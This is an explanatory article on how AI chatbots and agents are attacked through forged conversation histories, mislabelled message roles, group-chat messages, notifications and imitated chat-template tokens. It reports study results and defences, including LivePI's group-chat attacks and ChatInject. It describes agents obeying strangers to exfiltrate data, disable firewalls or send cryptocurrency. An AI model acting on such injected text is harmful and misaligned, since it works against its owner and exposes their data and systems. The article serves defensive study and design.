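- Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro

The model received essentially the same hostile text under different roles, ten times for each combination. In one task, the attacker wanted the shop's chatbot to write computer code, which amounts to free use of a model the owner pays for. In another, the attacker wanted it to misuse a notification tool to post a link in a channel the whole company reads.

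They also varied the system prompt. The lax version was based on a template that 36 percent of the live chatbots used, and the strict version on one that 33 percent used. The strictest version also explicitly prohibited coding.

Forged messages made unintended behaviour three to eight times as likely overall. Unauthorised tasks such as coding succeeded in 25 to 100 percent of cases when a plugin broke the role boundaries, compared with 0 to 25 percent when the boundaries were intact. The table gives the average success rates across models.

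| Attacker's aim | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get code written | Lax | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Get code written | Strict | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Get code written | Strict, bans coding | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Misuse a tool | Lax | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Misuse a tool | Strict | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| Misuse a tool | Strict, bans coding | 60% | 71% | 37% |

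The column for forged system messages covers only OpenAI's five models, because Anthropic's and Google's accepted only one system message at the time and usually returned an error if a plugin sent more. The averages also hide large differences between models. Under the strictest prompt, a forged system message made GPT-4.1-mini write code in all ten runs and o4-mini in two, while the other three models never did. The percentages are rough because each combination was run only ten times.

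Stricter prompts clearly helped against the coding task. They were enough on their own against an ordinary user message, but a forged system message still succeeded about a quarter of the time when the prompt explicitly banned coding.

They didn't help against misuse of the tool, and attacks using forged messages even succeeded more often. The high success rate for ordinary user messages comes mostly from the three Gemini models and Claude Haiku 3.5, which complied in every run. For OpenAI's models, that rate never exceeded 2 percent. Intact roles therefore protected only the models that gave user messages less authority, not those that would follow the attacker's text under any label. When the researchers rewrote the tool's own instructions to name the permitted channel and topics and reject attempts to change them, attack success fell by 40 to 75 percent.

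All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may differ for current ones. But better training may not remove the problem. Kaya and colleagues point out that models trained on the instruction hierarchy learn to give system messages the most weight, so an attacker who changes a message's label from user to system gains the authority meant for the developer.

### Customer reviews filed as system messages

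An attacker may not need to forge anything if the plugin assigns the wrong role to a website's text. Of the 15 plugins that could pass such text, including customer reviews, to the model, seven gave it the system role, four the assistant role, three the user role and only one the tool role.

For most of the commercial plugins, Kaya and colleagues couldn't directly see which role the source material had, so they configured the chatbot to report it, asked about five products and took the majority answer. This method was correct in their tests, but it is less certain than the provider logs they used for the WordPress plugins.

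To find out whether real chatbots were reading customers' text, the researchers randomly chose 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about customers' complaints, and 13 gave details that came from reviews. This is probably an undercount, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several declined to answer. The researchers planted nothing on live sites, so the result measures exposure rather than attacks.

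Researchers planted a review on their own test site, written to make the chatbot search for a competing brand and show the results to an innocent customer. The attack succeeded least often when the review arrived under the tool role, and up to five times as often under other arrangements. Even with the tool role and a strict system prompt, it still worked about 5 to 10 percent of the time.

Moving the history to the server wouldn't fix this, because the server would still store a stranger's review as a system message and send it to the model each time. The researchers suggest keeping such text out, and built a tool that finds the customer-written parts of a page so that the owner can exclude them. On ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm and cost about five US cents a page.

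### What the plugin makers did

Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight vulnerable plugins about the forged histories in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its server and introduced stricter prompt templates. That plugin ran on about 4,000 sites in August 2024, so the fix covered roughly half of the affected sites.

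The second most popular plugin, used on about 2,400 sites, remained vulnerable. Its maker acknowledged the problem but said that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". The plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message. The other six makers had not fixed the flaw by the time of the paper. The researchers also told the makers of the two largest plugins about the customer reviews, but neither had acted.

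The history flaw had gone unnoticed for nearly two years, even though security researchers were already examining some of these products. The two most popular WordPress plugins each had more than ten published vulnerabilities of conventional kinds. Security reviewers had apparently not treated the conversation as something to protect.

### Forged turns in the laboratory

Laboratory studies have mostly used forged assistant turns for jailbreaking. They show how readily models accept a forged history, but not how often an attack on someone else's application would succeed.

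In 2024, Wei and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, against an attacker who could not edit the stored history. They placed an invented exchange that imitated the chat format inside an ordinary user message and asked each model to repeat its last reply. With the best imitation their search found, the models repeated the invented reply instead of the real one in 82 to 99 percent of trials.

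The attack is easier for a caller who supplies the whole history. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) added an invented assistant reply to the history and then requested material that the provider prohibits. Of 18 models, 16 complied with at least one of 11 prohibited tasks, and the two Llama 2 models refused them all. One success in five attempts counted as compliance, which favored the attacker. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates within ten attempts of 82 percent on GPT-4o and 89 percent on a small Llama 3.1 model.

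Microsoft's blog post *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), which accompanied Russinovich and Salem's paper, lists Copilot and ChatGPT as not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their own servers. This storage prevents clients from supplying a forged history, but it doesn't stop Wei and colleagues' imitated exchanges, which arrive in the new message without changing the stored history.

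In 2026, Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, published tests of a narrower case called prefill, in which the caller writes the opening of the assistant's next reply and the model continues from there. Do made 420 attempts per model. Among seven models that accepted prefill, the success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was zero for three models whose providers rejected the request before it reached the model. These rates aren't comparable with Russinovich and Salem's much higher ones, because Do counted every attempt separately.

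### What providers now refuse and allow

Several providers have responded by rejecting any history that ends with an assistant message. According to Do, these include OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock service and Anthropic, which removed prefill with Claude 4.6. Google's cloud service rejects such histories for some models but not others. Ollama, vLLM and TGI, popular programs for running models on your own machines, don't check the order of messages by default, so whoever runs them has to add the check.

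This rule applies only to the last message. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes how Agno, a framework for building agents, automatically adds a user message when a conversation would otherwise end with an assistant turn. This keeps legitimate programs working, but it also shows that the provider checks the position of messages and not who wrote them. A forged assistant turn earlier in the history satisfies the rule as well as a real one.

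Anthropic has since introduced a feature that comes closer to checking the history itself. Its models return their reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the developer's program sends back with later requests. According to the *Preserved thinking* page of Anthropic's developer documentation, each block on recent models is tied to the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. If any of these has changed, the interface either returns an error or drops the block, depending on a setting.

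According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, this check began on 1 September 2026 for new accounts on Claude Fable 5.1. It now applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August.

According to a help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic introduced the check to hinder illicit distillation, not to stop forged turns. In illicit distillation, someone trains a rival model on Claude's output. Editing the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to print the reasoning that the encryption was supposed to hide.

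The check therefore doesn't fully protect against forgery. It detects changes made after the model produced a block, so a message that was fabricated from the start passes. If the history has no thinking blocks, the interface has nothing to compare. If the developer has chosen to drop mismatched blocks, the altered request still goes through. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes a signature that verifies that Claude generated a thinking block, but the signature doesn't establish who wrote the visible replies around it. Developers who let browsers supply the history shouldn't rely on the provider to detect forgeries.

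In another respect, providers have become more permissive. When Kaya and colleagues ran their tests, a forged system message in the middle of a conversation usually caused an error with Anthropic's models, but its recent models accept system messages there. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, later system messages take precedence over earlier ones and over the main system prompt, and in a beta version they can also add or withdraw tools.

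Anthropic tells developers to keep third-party content out of these messages and put it in tool results. Following this advice and the placement rules doesn't establish who wrote a message, so a chatbot that forwards messages with whatever roles the browser assigns could now be open to forgeries that the provider would have refused in 2025.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to keep the history on the application's server. Kaya and colleagues recommend this, or using the provider's own storage, as a first step. Visitors then cannot edit the record, and the owner has a copy to inspect after an incident. Russinovich and Salem object that storing every user's conversations can be expensive. That is a serious concern for a provider with millions of users, but less so for a shop or a venue, which can delete its short conversations after a few days.

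An application that has to leave the history with the client can sign it instead. The server uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text, then sends the text and code to the browser. When the text comes back, the server recomputes the code, which won't match the original if the text has changed. The visitor can't make a valid code without the key. Russinovich and Salem consider signing easier to scale than storing histories on the server. They propose that model providers sign histories, and Kaya and colleagues propose that plugins do it.

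If each signature covers only one message, a visitor could leave out a genuine message, reorder messages or copy one in from another conversation. The server should sign the whole sequence together with the conversation's identifier. Even then, an older copy remains valid, so a visitor could return to an earlier point in the conversation unless the server stores a record of the latest version. This may not matter for questions about room prices, but it could matter if the chatbot has already made a booking.

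Signatures are less useful when the attacker runs the model. Someone with an open-weight model on their own computer can skip any check in the surrounding software, and Russinovich and Salem think the model itself would have to be redesigned to reject unsigned histories. This limit applies to people jailbreaking a model they run themselves. A venue that runs an open-weight model on its own server can still verify signatures before the model reads anything, and its visitors can't skip that check.

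A server can also reject any message from the browser whose role isn't user. Ideally, it accepts only one new message, ignores any role label and assigns the user role itself. This small change stops forged system and assistant messages. The model still needs the chatbot's real earlier replies, so the server also has to get those from its own storage or from a signed copy.

Limits on prefill are worth having because they don't hinder an ordinary chatbot, but they protect only the end of the history. The provider enforces them, so they can also disappear if the developer switches to another provider or to a self-hosted model. Do advises teams to test for prefill even when their current provider blocks it.

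For the venue's chatbot, the best choice is probably to store the history on the server and accept only new user messages from the browser. Signing the history makes sense if the site can't store conversations, for example because of a privacy promise. Either way, the visitor could still write a message that imitates a conversation, or post a review that the chatbot later reads.

### When developers need to edit the history

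The plugin maker had good reason to want messages to stay editable, since developers edit them to shorten long conversations, correct mistakes, remove passwords and show the model sample answers. Do notes that developers also used prefill to make a model reply in a particular data format or skip an introduction. Anthropic now recommends other features for that purpose, such as structured outputs.

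Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier context has legitimate uses and that its check can disrupt programs that summarise old messages, insert reminders or change tools. It offers a summarising feature and a way to change tools without altering earlier turns. Developers whose programs still fail the check can drop the affected thinking blocks, but the model then answers without that reasoning and may produce more text, which costs more.

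Security can require editing the message history, so a rule against all changes would leave hostile text in place. If Ana's colleague finds a hostile email in her assistant's history, he will want to remove it. Anthropic advises developers who remove injected text to also remove every thinking block that comes after the text's first appearance.

For all of these uses, the server can edit the history itself instead of accepting a rewritten one from a visitor's browser. If it signs histories, it can then sign the new version. When a visitor wants to make a change, such as deleting a question or getting a new answer, the browser can request that action, and the server can check that it is allowed and apply it to its own copy. The plugin maker could have kept many editing features this way, but would have had to rebuild the workflows that send back a whole list of messages.

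When messages are edited on the server, the developer and anyone who breaks into the server can still forge turns. The server should keep the original messages with a record of who changed what, as OpenClaw does when an operator rewinds a session. An investigator could then tell whether the chatbot offered the room for 40 euros or someone edited its answer afterwards.

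## Choosing a role for messages from chat channels

Ben typed the request for the floor plan himself, the chat app delivered it unchanged, and a signed or server-side history would record it correctly. The gateway still has to assign it a role before the model reads it, and none of the four usual roles stands for a person in the conversation whom the assistant doesn't work for. The gateway can't add such a role, because the model provider decides which roles its interface accepts.

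### Four ways to file one message

The simplest option is to give everyone except the bot the user role, which takes little programming. The model then treats Ben's message as a request and answers it, which is what people want from an assistant in a family chat or a small team. But the model can't distinguish Ben's requests from Ana's unless the wording shows who sent them. If Ben asks for a list of Ana's clients, the model receives this only as a request from "the user".

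The gateway can keep the user role and add a text label identifying the sender, which the role can't do. It gets the sender's identity from the chat platform. Because the label is ordinary text, this method works with every provider, but nothing forces the model to act on the label. The model has to connect the label with the right message and work out what that sender may ask for. Senders can also write text that resembles a label, so the gateway has to make its own labels distinguishable from message text.

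Under the tool role, Ben's message would reach the assistant as information, like the venue's email, rather than as a request. This works well for messages the assistant only needs to know about but poorly for requests, because a model that followed the role strictly would never act on a request from anyone but Ana.

Delivering Ben's messages as tool results also poses a technical problem, because a tool result answers a call that the model made, and OpenClaw stores each result with that call's identifier. The model makes no call when Ben types a message, so the gateway would have to invent one and add a forged turn to the history. A cleaner design gives the assistant a tool for reading the group chat, which it can call when Ana asks what people have said.

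The system role suits facts that the gateway establishes, such as which app a message came from and whether the chat is a group. It is a poor place for anything a participant typed, because that would give Ben's words more authority than Ana's. Developers still put such text there, as in the website plugins that filed customer reviews as system messages.

### Fifteen out of fifteen in group chats

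In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested on a working assistant how much the route of an attack matters. They installed OpenClaw 2026.3.24 on a rented server and connected it to real test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail. The agent could run commands, read files and use a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

The attacks arrived by seven routes, which the paper calls surfaces. Three were group chats, and the others were email, a file on the server, a tutorial on GitHub's note-sharing service Gist, and links to code repositories. The attacker had five possible goals:

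- find files about cryptocurrency wallets and email the findings to an outsider
- switch off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download and run an untrusted script
- forward a summary of private email
- send cryptocurrency

Only some combinations were feasible, which left 169 cases. The attacker posted one message for each of the five goals in each group chat, for 15 cases. Email, the file and the Gist had 50 cases each, because the researchers combined the five goals with ten ways of presenting the attack. Repository links had four cases.

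An attack counted as a success only if the attacker's text influenced the agent and the agent reached the attacker's goal. GPT-5.3 judged the records, and where a goal left traces, such as a sent email or a changed security setting, the researchers checked those too. The table shows the number of successes, calculated from the published percentages.

| Where the attack arrived | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
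|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Email | 50 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| File on the server | 50 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 25 | 15 |
| Repository links | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gist | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 169 | 18 (10.7%) | 28 (16.6%) | 46 (27.2%) | 47 (27.8%) | 50 (29.6%) |
| All except group chats | 154 | 3 (1.9%) | 13 (8.4%) | 31 (20.1%) | 32 (20.8%) | 35 (22.7%) |

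Every attack in a group chat succeeded with every model, while email attacks succeeded in 2 to 20 percent of cases. The attacker's account only needed to be in the same group. It had never gone through pairing and couldn't have sent the assistant a direct message.

The overall rates hide this difference, most of all for Claude Opus 4.6. Group chats account for 15 of its 18 failures, and without them its failure rate falls from 10.7 percent to 1.9 percent (3 of 154 cases). Two of those three failures came from repository links, where the harmful code runs as soon as the agent installs or imports a package, so the model doesn't have to follow any injected text. The third came from an email, and was the only failure among the 150 cases outside group chats in which the attacker hid instructions in something the agent read.

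An overall rate also depends on how many cases of each kind a benchmark contains. Group chats make up only 9 percent of LivePI. If the researchers had tried ten presentations per goal for group chats, as they did for email, and all had worked, Claude's overall rate would have been about 50 percent with no change in the model. Someone choosing a model for Ana's assistant should therefore look at the row for the channel she uses.

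### Does the user role explain the result?

To find out why group chats did so badly, Zhao and colleagues read the gateway's code. The gateway gave group members' messages the role "user", the same role it gave the owner's. It gave tool output, which included the emails, the file and the Gist, the role "toolResult". They call this difference "one principal proximate cause in our deployment". They also conclude that reserving some tools for the owner isn't enough, because a stranger's message can still influence what the model decides to do.

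The code clearly shows which role each text received, but the evidence that the role caused the gap in success rates is much weaker, because the group attacks differed from the others in several ways.

Each group message mentioned the agent and asked it to do something. In the email cases, the owner had asked the agent to check its recent mail and reply, and one of the emails contained the attack. An agent may be more likely to act on a request addressed to it than on an instruction it finds while doing another task, whatever the message's role.

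The attacker in the group also had permission to give the agent tasks, because the researchers ran the groups under the open policy, which lets any member trigger the assistant. An agent that obeys a member under that policy is in one sense working as configured, even if no sensible owner would want it to send money to a stranger.

The wording also differed. Group-chat attacks stated the attacker's request plainly, while the email, file and Gist attacks used ten kinds of disguise, so the results can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the channel. No run kept the message the same and changed only its role.

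Other rows of the table suggest that the role is only part of the explanation. The file and the Gist both reached the model as tool output, with the same ten disguises and the same five goals. Yet GLM-5 failed in 25 of 50 cases with the file and GPT-5.3-Codex failed in 17, while neither failed in any case with the Gist. Something else had a large effect, perhaps the task the owner had set or the kind of document the agent was reading.

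Kaya and colleagues provide better evidence that roles matter. In their website chatbot, an injection in a customer review succeeded least often when the review had the tool role. The user role probably contributed to LivePI's result too, but nobody has measured by how much. A direct test would post the same message in the same group many times and vary whether the gateway stores it as a plain user message, a labelled user message or a tool result.

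Such a test would also show whether sender labels help. Zhao and colleagues report which role the stored group messages had but not the full text around them, which may already have named the sender. If it did, their result is evidence against sender labels as well as against the plain user role.

It is also uncertain how many installations resemble the one they tested. The paper describes the open policy as OpenClaw's default, but the early April 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Groups* says the default is an allowlist. OpenClaw still described group access that way in November. An operator who kept the documented default would have stopped this attacker before the model read anything. Requiring a mention would not have helped, since every attack contained one.

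Fifteen successes in 15 attempts don't establish a true rate of 100 percent either. If the rate were 78 percent, an unbroken run of 15 would still happen about once in 40 tries, so the usual 95 percent confidence interval reaches down to about 78 percent. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but the attacker made only five requests and posted each on three apps connected to the same gateway. Counting them as five attempts lowers the bound to about 48 percent. The agreement among five different models makes a rate that low hard to believe for this installation, but it is weak evidence about other groups, wordings or gateways.

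Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that combined a text filter with a check on tool calls and did not give group members a new role. This fits the evidence, because a developer who changed only the role would be relying on an effect of unknown size.

### Outside text in the system role

At least twice in early 2026, OpenClaw gave outside text more authority than a user message has. Both times, the text looked like background information rather than a message from a person.

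In one case, OpenClaw could include a Slack channel's topic and description in the system prompt. These describe the channel's purpose, which is useful context for an assistant. However, NVD's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that this could let untrusted text pass as "higher-trust system input". Version 2026.2.3 fixed the flaw, which affected versions up to 2026.2.2.

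Anyone who could edit the topic could have exploited this flaw without messaging the assistant, so a list of permitted senders would not have stopped them. A chat message eventually drops out of the history, but the gateway sends the system prompt with every request, so a hostile topic would have remained in effect until somebody changed it.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) describes the flaw as remote code execution in its title but rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The score is for an attack that is difficult, needs some action by a user and does limited damage. On an installation whose agent can run commands without approval, the title may be more accurate than the score. The damage depends on the agent's tools, which differ between installations, so a single score can't reflect the risk to each one.

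The other case involved webhooks, which are addresses where one program can notify another of an event. OpenClaw has a webhook for waking the assistant, such as when a monitoring service detects a problem. According to GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), published on 9 April, the gateway could place the text of such a notice in its trusted system channel, when it should have treated the text as an untrusted event. GitLab rates the flaw 7.8 (high), assuming that an attack is easy, needs no action by the user and can do severe damage. Version 2026.4.8 fixed it.

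The programmers may have trusted these notices because the sending program had to log in first. A login shows that the program was allowed to send a notice, but it doesn't show who wrote the text. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* now tells operators to treat webhook contents as untrusted even when they come from the operator's own systems.

A gateway can avoid both mistakes by checking who wrote each piece of text before assigning it a role. It can put "this is a group chat on Slack" in the system prompt because its own code produced that sentence. But people choose the group's name, topic and member nicknames, and some of them may be strangers.

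### Telling the owner from a stranger

Even when a message has a suitable role, it can lead the assistant to help the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 paper by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, studied autonomous agents that interacted with real people in a live laboratory and had lasting memory, email and the ability to run commands. It reported cases of agents complying with people who weren't their owners, and weaknesses that let one person impersonate another.

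Those failures call for different remedies. If the assistant mistakes Ben for Ana, a reliable sender label can correct the error. If it correctly identifies Ben but sends him the file anyway, a better label won't help, because the assistant lacks a rule about what Ben may have. The gateway has to identify Ana to the model as the owner and Ben as a guest, or withhold the tools a guest shouldn't use.

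OpenClaw lets operators withhold tools in this way, with settings that allow or forbid specific tools for each sender in a group. The gateway enforces these settings, so they apply even if the model fails to follow its instructions. But the gateway has to identify the sender correctly, and an earlier version could get this wrong. GitLab's *GHSA-wpph-cjgr-7c39* (2026) describes how a rule written for one privileged sender could also apply to another person whose display name or username matched it. People can change those names, so a guest could have gained access to the owner's tools.

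The flaw affected rules that didn't specify what kind of identifier they contained. Operators now state whether an entry is a platform ID, a phone number, a username or a display name, and OpenClaw reads older entries as IDs only. The current settings still accept display names, so an operator who wants to give Ana more tools than Ben should use her platform ID.

The same caution applies to labels that only the model reads. "Ana" is a poor label if anyone in the chat can call themselves Ana. A platform ID is harder to fake, but the model can't connect it to a person unless the gateway also identifies its owner.

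### Messages that the assistant only reads aloud

An assistant can also read messages without taking requests from their senders. On Android phones, the owner can ask Google's Gemini what notifications have arrived, and Gemini fetches them with a tool and summarises them. A stranger who sends a text message is not addressing Gemini. This resembles the arrangement in which Ana's assistant looks up the group chat only when she asks.

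*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, shows that this arrangement can fail too. The researchers found that someone who could trigger a notification on the victim's phone could influence what Gemini said and did. An attacker could trigger one through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram or an ordinary text message, so knowing the victim's phone number or account could be enough.

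In demonstrations, the researchers got Gemini to open a victim's smart windows and to start a Zoom call that streamed video from the phone. They also had it save false information in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task that read the victim's recent messages. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's Google account, so the false information could carry over to the victim's other devices.

Some effects only required the assistant to speak. Gemini could announce a fake message from the victim's manager, and the researchers could attribute a false message to a real contact without knowing the contact's name in advance. People often use this feature while driving, when they can't check the screen. SafeBreach argues that messaging is more dangerous than calendar invitations, which it had studied earlier, because people already trust what their contacts tell them.

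SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that it had mitigated the problem by improving its content classifier, a program that screens text for attacks. SafeBreach published the research on 3 June 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims.

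SafeBreach published its demonstrations without success rates, so they can't be compared with LivePI's figures for email or group chats. The demonstrations do show that messages can be harmful even when a tool fetches them at the owner's request. Models are supposed to treat text in the tool role as information, but they can fail to do so.

The false announcements can be partly prevented outside the model. The phone correctly records which app and contact each notification came from, so an assistant could announce the sender from that record and use the model only for the content of the message. A false message might still mislead the owner, but the assistant would announce it with the name of the account that sent it.

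### How OpenClaw labels group messages now

OpenClaw gives messages from chat channels the user role. According to OpenClaw's *Messages*, as of May 2026, the gateway puts the sender's label before the current message in a group. It puts earlier messages, quoted replies, forwarded text and channel details in separate blocks, which also have the user role but carry a note that their contents are untrusted.

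The source code follows a stricter rule for the system prompt, which includes the app, the account and the type of chat, all of which the gateway determines itself. In a code comment, programmers are told to keep out anything an attacker could control, such as sender names and group subjects. The prompt also excludes message identifiers because they change with every message, and providers can reuse earlier processing only if the start of the prompt stays the same.

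The October version of OpenClaw's *Groups* confirms that group names and participants' labels reach the model as untrusted data, not as system instructions. The Slack topics, by contrast, were once included in the system instructions.

The gateway saves the sender's details as text inside the stored user message, so the model can still see who wrote a message several turns later, as long as the message stays in the history. OpenClaw strips these details from the conversation on screen, so anyone who wants to check them has to open the transcript.

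The block that describes the sender marks all its contents as equally untrusted, though it can contain both a display name, which the sender chooses, and a platform ID, which the sender usually can't choose. It also has no field for whether the sender is the owner, so unless another part of the prompt identifies the owner, the model can't tell whether Ben has the owner's authority.

A group message that mentions the assistant counts as a user request if the gateway lets its sender trigger the assistant. This hasn't changed since LivePI. If the operator admits Ben, the model receives his request under the same role as Ana's, and the main thing distinguishing the two is a label. Nobody appears to have repeated the LivePI group attacks on the current version, so how much the current labels help is unknown.

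In groups that require a mention, OpenClaw stores messages that don't mention the assistant and adds up to 20 of the most recent as untrusted context the next time somebody triggers the assistant. In groups where the assistant responds to everything, these messages count as user requests by default, but an operator can turn them into "room events", which give the model quiet context and don't enter the history as requests. This comes close to a role for other participants. OpenClaw had to build it from text and settings because the providers' interfaces don't offer such a role.

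The gateway chooses the available tools based only on who made the current request, even when the prompt includes other people's messages. This works well when Ben asks for something himself, because the gateway can limit him to a guest's tools. It protects less when Ana makes the request. Suppose that Ben asks for the floor plan and the client list without mentioning the assistant, and Ana then tells it to answer the open questions in the chat. The model reads Ben's message as context but has all of Ana's tools, and it alone judges whether her instruction covers the client list.

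### A choice for Ana's group

For Ana's group, it is probably best to put messages from people who may ask the assistant for things in a labelled user role, and everyone else's messages in untrusted context. If Ben may ask about the workshop, his questions should reach the model as requests, with a label based on his platform ID, and the gateway should mark him as a guest. The gateway should also restrict his tools, so that a request for the client list fails even if the model tries to fulfil it.

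If Ben doesn't need to give the assistant tasks, Ana's colleague can leave him off the list of permitted senders. The assistant can then read his messages when Ana asks about them. They go under the tool role if the gateway fetches them with a tool. This is less convenient, since Ana has to pass on every request. Her instructions also matter more, because "tell Ben what the room costs" leaves the model much less to decide than "do whatever Ben needs".

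A public channel with hundreds of members requires more caution. The assistant can't know most of them, so labeling messages with their names does little to help it judge whom to trust. The operator should use a sender allowlist. If the assistant has to answer strangers, as in a support forum, it should have only tools that any stranger can safely use.

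## Writing messages into the prompt without letting text imitate structure

Once the gateway has chosen a role for Ben's message, it writes the message into the single text that the model reads. The role applies to everything between two special tokens. If Ben's message contains characters that the model reads as a special token, the message can seem to end early, and the rest can look as if it came from someone with more authority.

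### The same characters, read in two ways

A language model takes numbers as input, so a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces, or tokens, and replaces each with its number from a fixed list. The list includes words, parts of words, and special tokens. Only the chat template should be able to produce special tokens.

However, each special token also has a written form, and many programs fill in the template first and then encode the whole text at once. The tokenizer therefore encodes a marker from the template and the same characters inside a message identically. In the schematic below, ▲ stands for the written form of a token that opens a message and ▼ for one that closes it, and the circled numbers are the tokens' reserved numbers. The sender has asked a harmless question about the marker.

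| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Message as typed | What does ▲ mean? |
| Text after the template | ▲ What does ▲ mean? ▼ |
| Encoded all at once | ① What does ① mean? ② |
| Encoded with the message kept apart | ① What does ▲ mean? ② |

In the third row, the model receives a second opening in the middle of the question. In the fourth, it receives the ▲ in the question as ordinary characters. A text-only log looks the same in both cases.

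Mistral AI, a French model developer, explains in its documentation that if a template uses ordinary text as role markers, nothing stops users from typing them. Reserving token numbers for the markers solves this only if the tokenizer never assigns those numbers to message text. Yang, Jang and Lim (*Nameless Tokenization*, 2026) checked 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers, and every one turned typed markers into reserved tokens. In 99.6 percent of them, this also happened through the standard function that fills in the chat template. Willison (2024) had expected that function to handle the problem, but asked for confirmation.

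The problem mainly affects people who run an open-weight model themselves. According to OpenClaw, model servers including vLLM, SGLang, TGI and LM Studio sometimes read these characters as real boundaries, while OpenAI and Anthropic filter requests on their side. The confusion can also do damage without any injection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) reports that text containing the markers for an image or video could crash vLLM, because the server looked for a file that wasn't there.

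### What ChatInject found

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) measured how much this kind of imitation helps an attacker. Text inside a tool result copied a chat template's format, so that part of the result looked like separate messages from more trusted roles. The attacker controlled only the tool result and couldn't see the owner's request or the system prompt.

The researchers compared this with the same instruction in plain text on two benchmarks. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, each with a simulated tool response, and checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool. They also used 389 cases from AgentDojo, in which agents carry out longer tasks involving Slack, travel and banking. The table shows attack success rates for the six open-weight models.

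| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, imitated template | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, imitated template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
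| Average | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |

On average, imitating the template tripled the attack success rate on InjecAgent and raised it sixfold on AgentDojo. Chang and colleagues attribute Grok-2's small increase on InjecAgent to its template, which separates the roles only weakly. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-2's rate tripled on AgentDojo.

They also replaced the single instruction with an invented, persuasive conversation. On InjecAgent, this attack succeeded in 52.3 percent of cases on average when the conversation imitated the template, but in only about 8 percent when it was plain text. Qwen3 was an exception on AgentDojo, where the plain-text conversation succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases, more than the single instruction did with imitated markers. A filter that removed every marker would not have changed that conversation.

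The templates of the three closed models, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are secret, so the researchers used templates from open models. With the most effective of these, the attack's success rate on AgentDojo rose from 6.4 to 40.1 percent for GPT-4o and from 8.2 to 37.0 percent for Grok-3, but only from 8.2 to 10.3 percent for Gemini. Many of the borrowed markers were probably not reserved tokens in these models, which suggests that a familiar format can mislead a model even when the tokenizer treats it as ordinary text.

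Chang and colleagues tested five defences, but only on Qwen3 and Grok-3. Three changed the prompt by warning the model about injected instructions, putting markers around tool output, or repeating the owner's request. Even with these defences, the template attack succeeded more often than the plain-text attack did with no defence at all. The other two, detectors that screen tool output, lowered the attack success rate. But they discarded the entire tool result whenever they flagged anything, so the agents completed fewer of their owners' tasks.

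### Reserved token or familiar appearance?

ChatInject changed the text and the reserved tokens together, so it couldn't show which of them misled the models. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* by giving each model identical text, once with the forged markers as reserved tokens and once with them as ordinary characters. They corrected for the extra tokens that the second version needs.

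Without the reserved tokens, attack success on InjecAgent fell by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, but by at most 8 points on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B could still work out the false boundary from the text while reasoning. When the researchers switched its reasoning off, the drop grew to 50 points.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect at first. They hid an instruction in the material for simple tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and counted an attack as successful if a chosen string appeared in the answer. Averaged over five models, a forged turn succeeded 99.9 percent of the time with reserved tokens and 92.8 percent without them. The same instruction succeeded about 62 percent of the time with no forged boundary, so most of the forged turn's advantage came from the appearance of the text.

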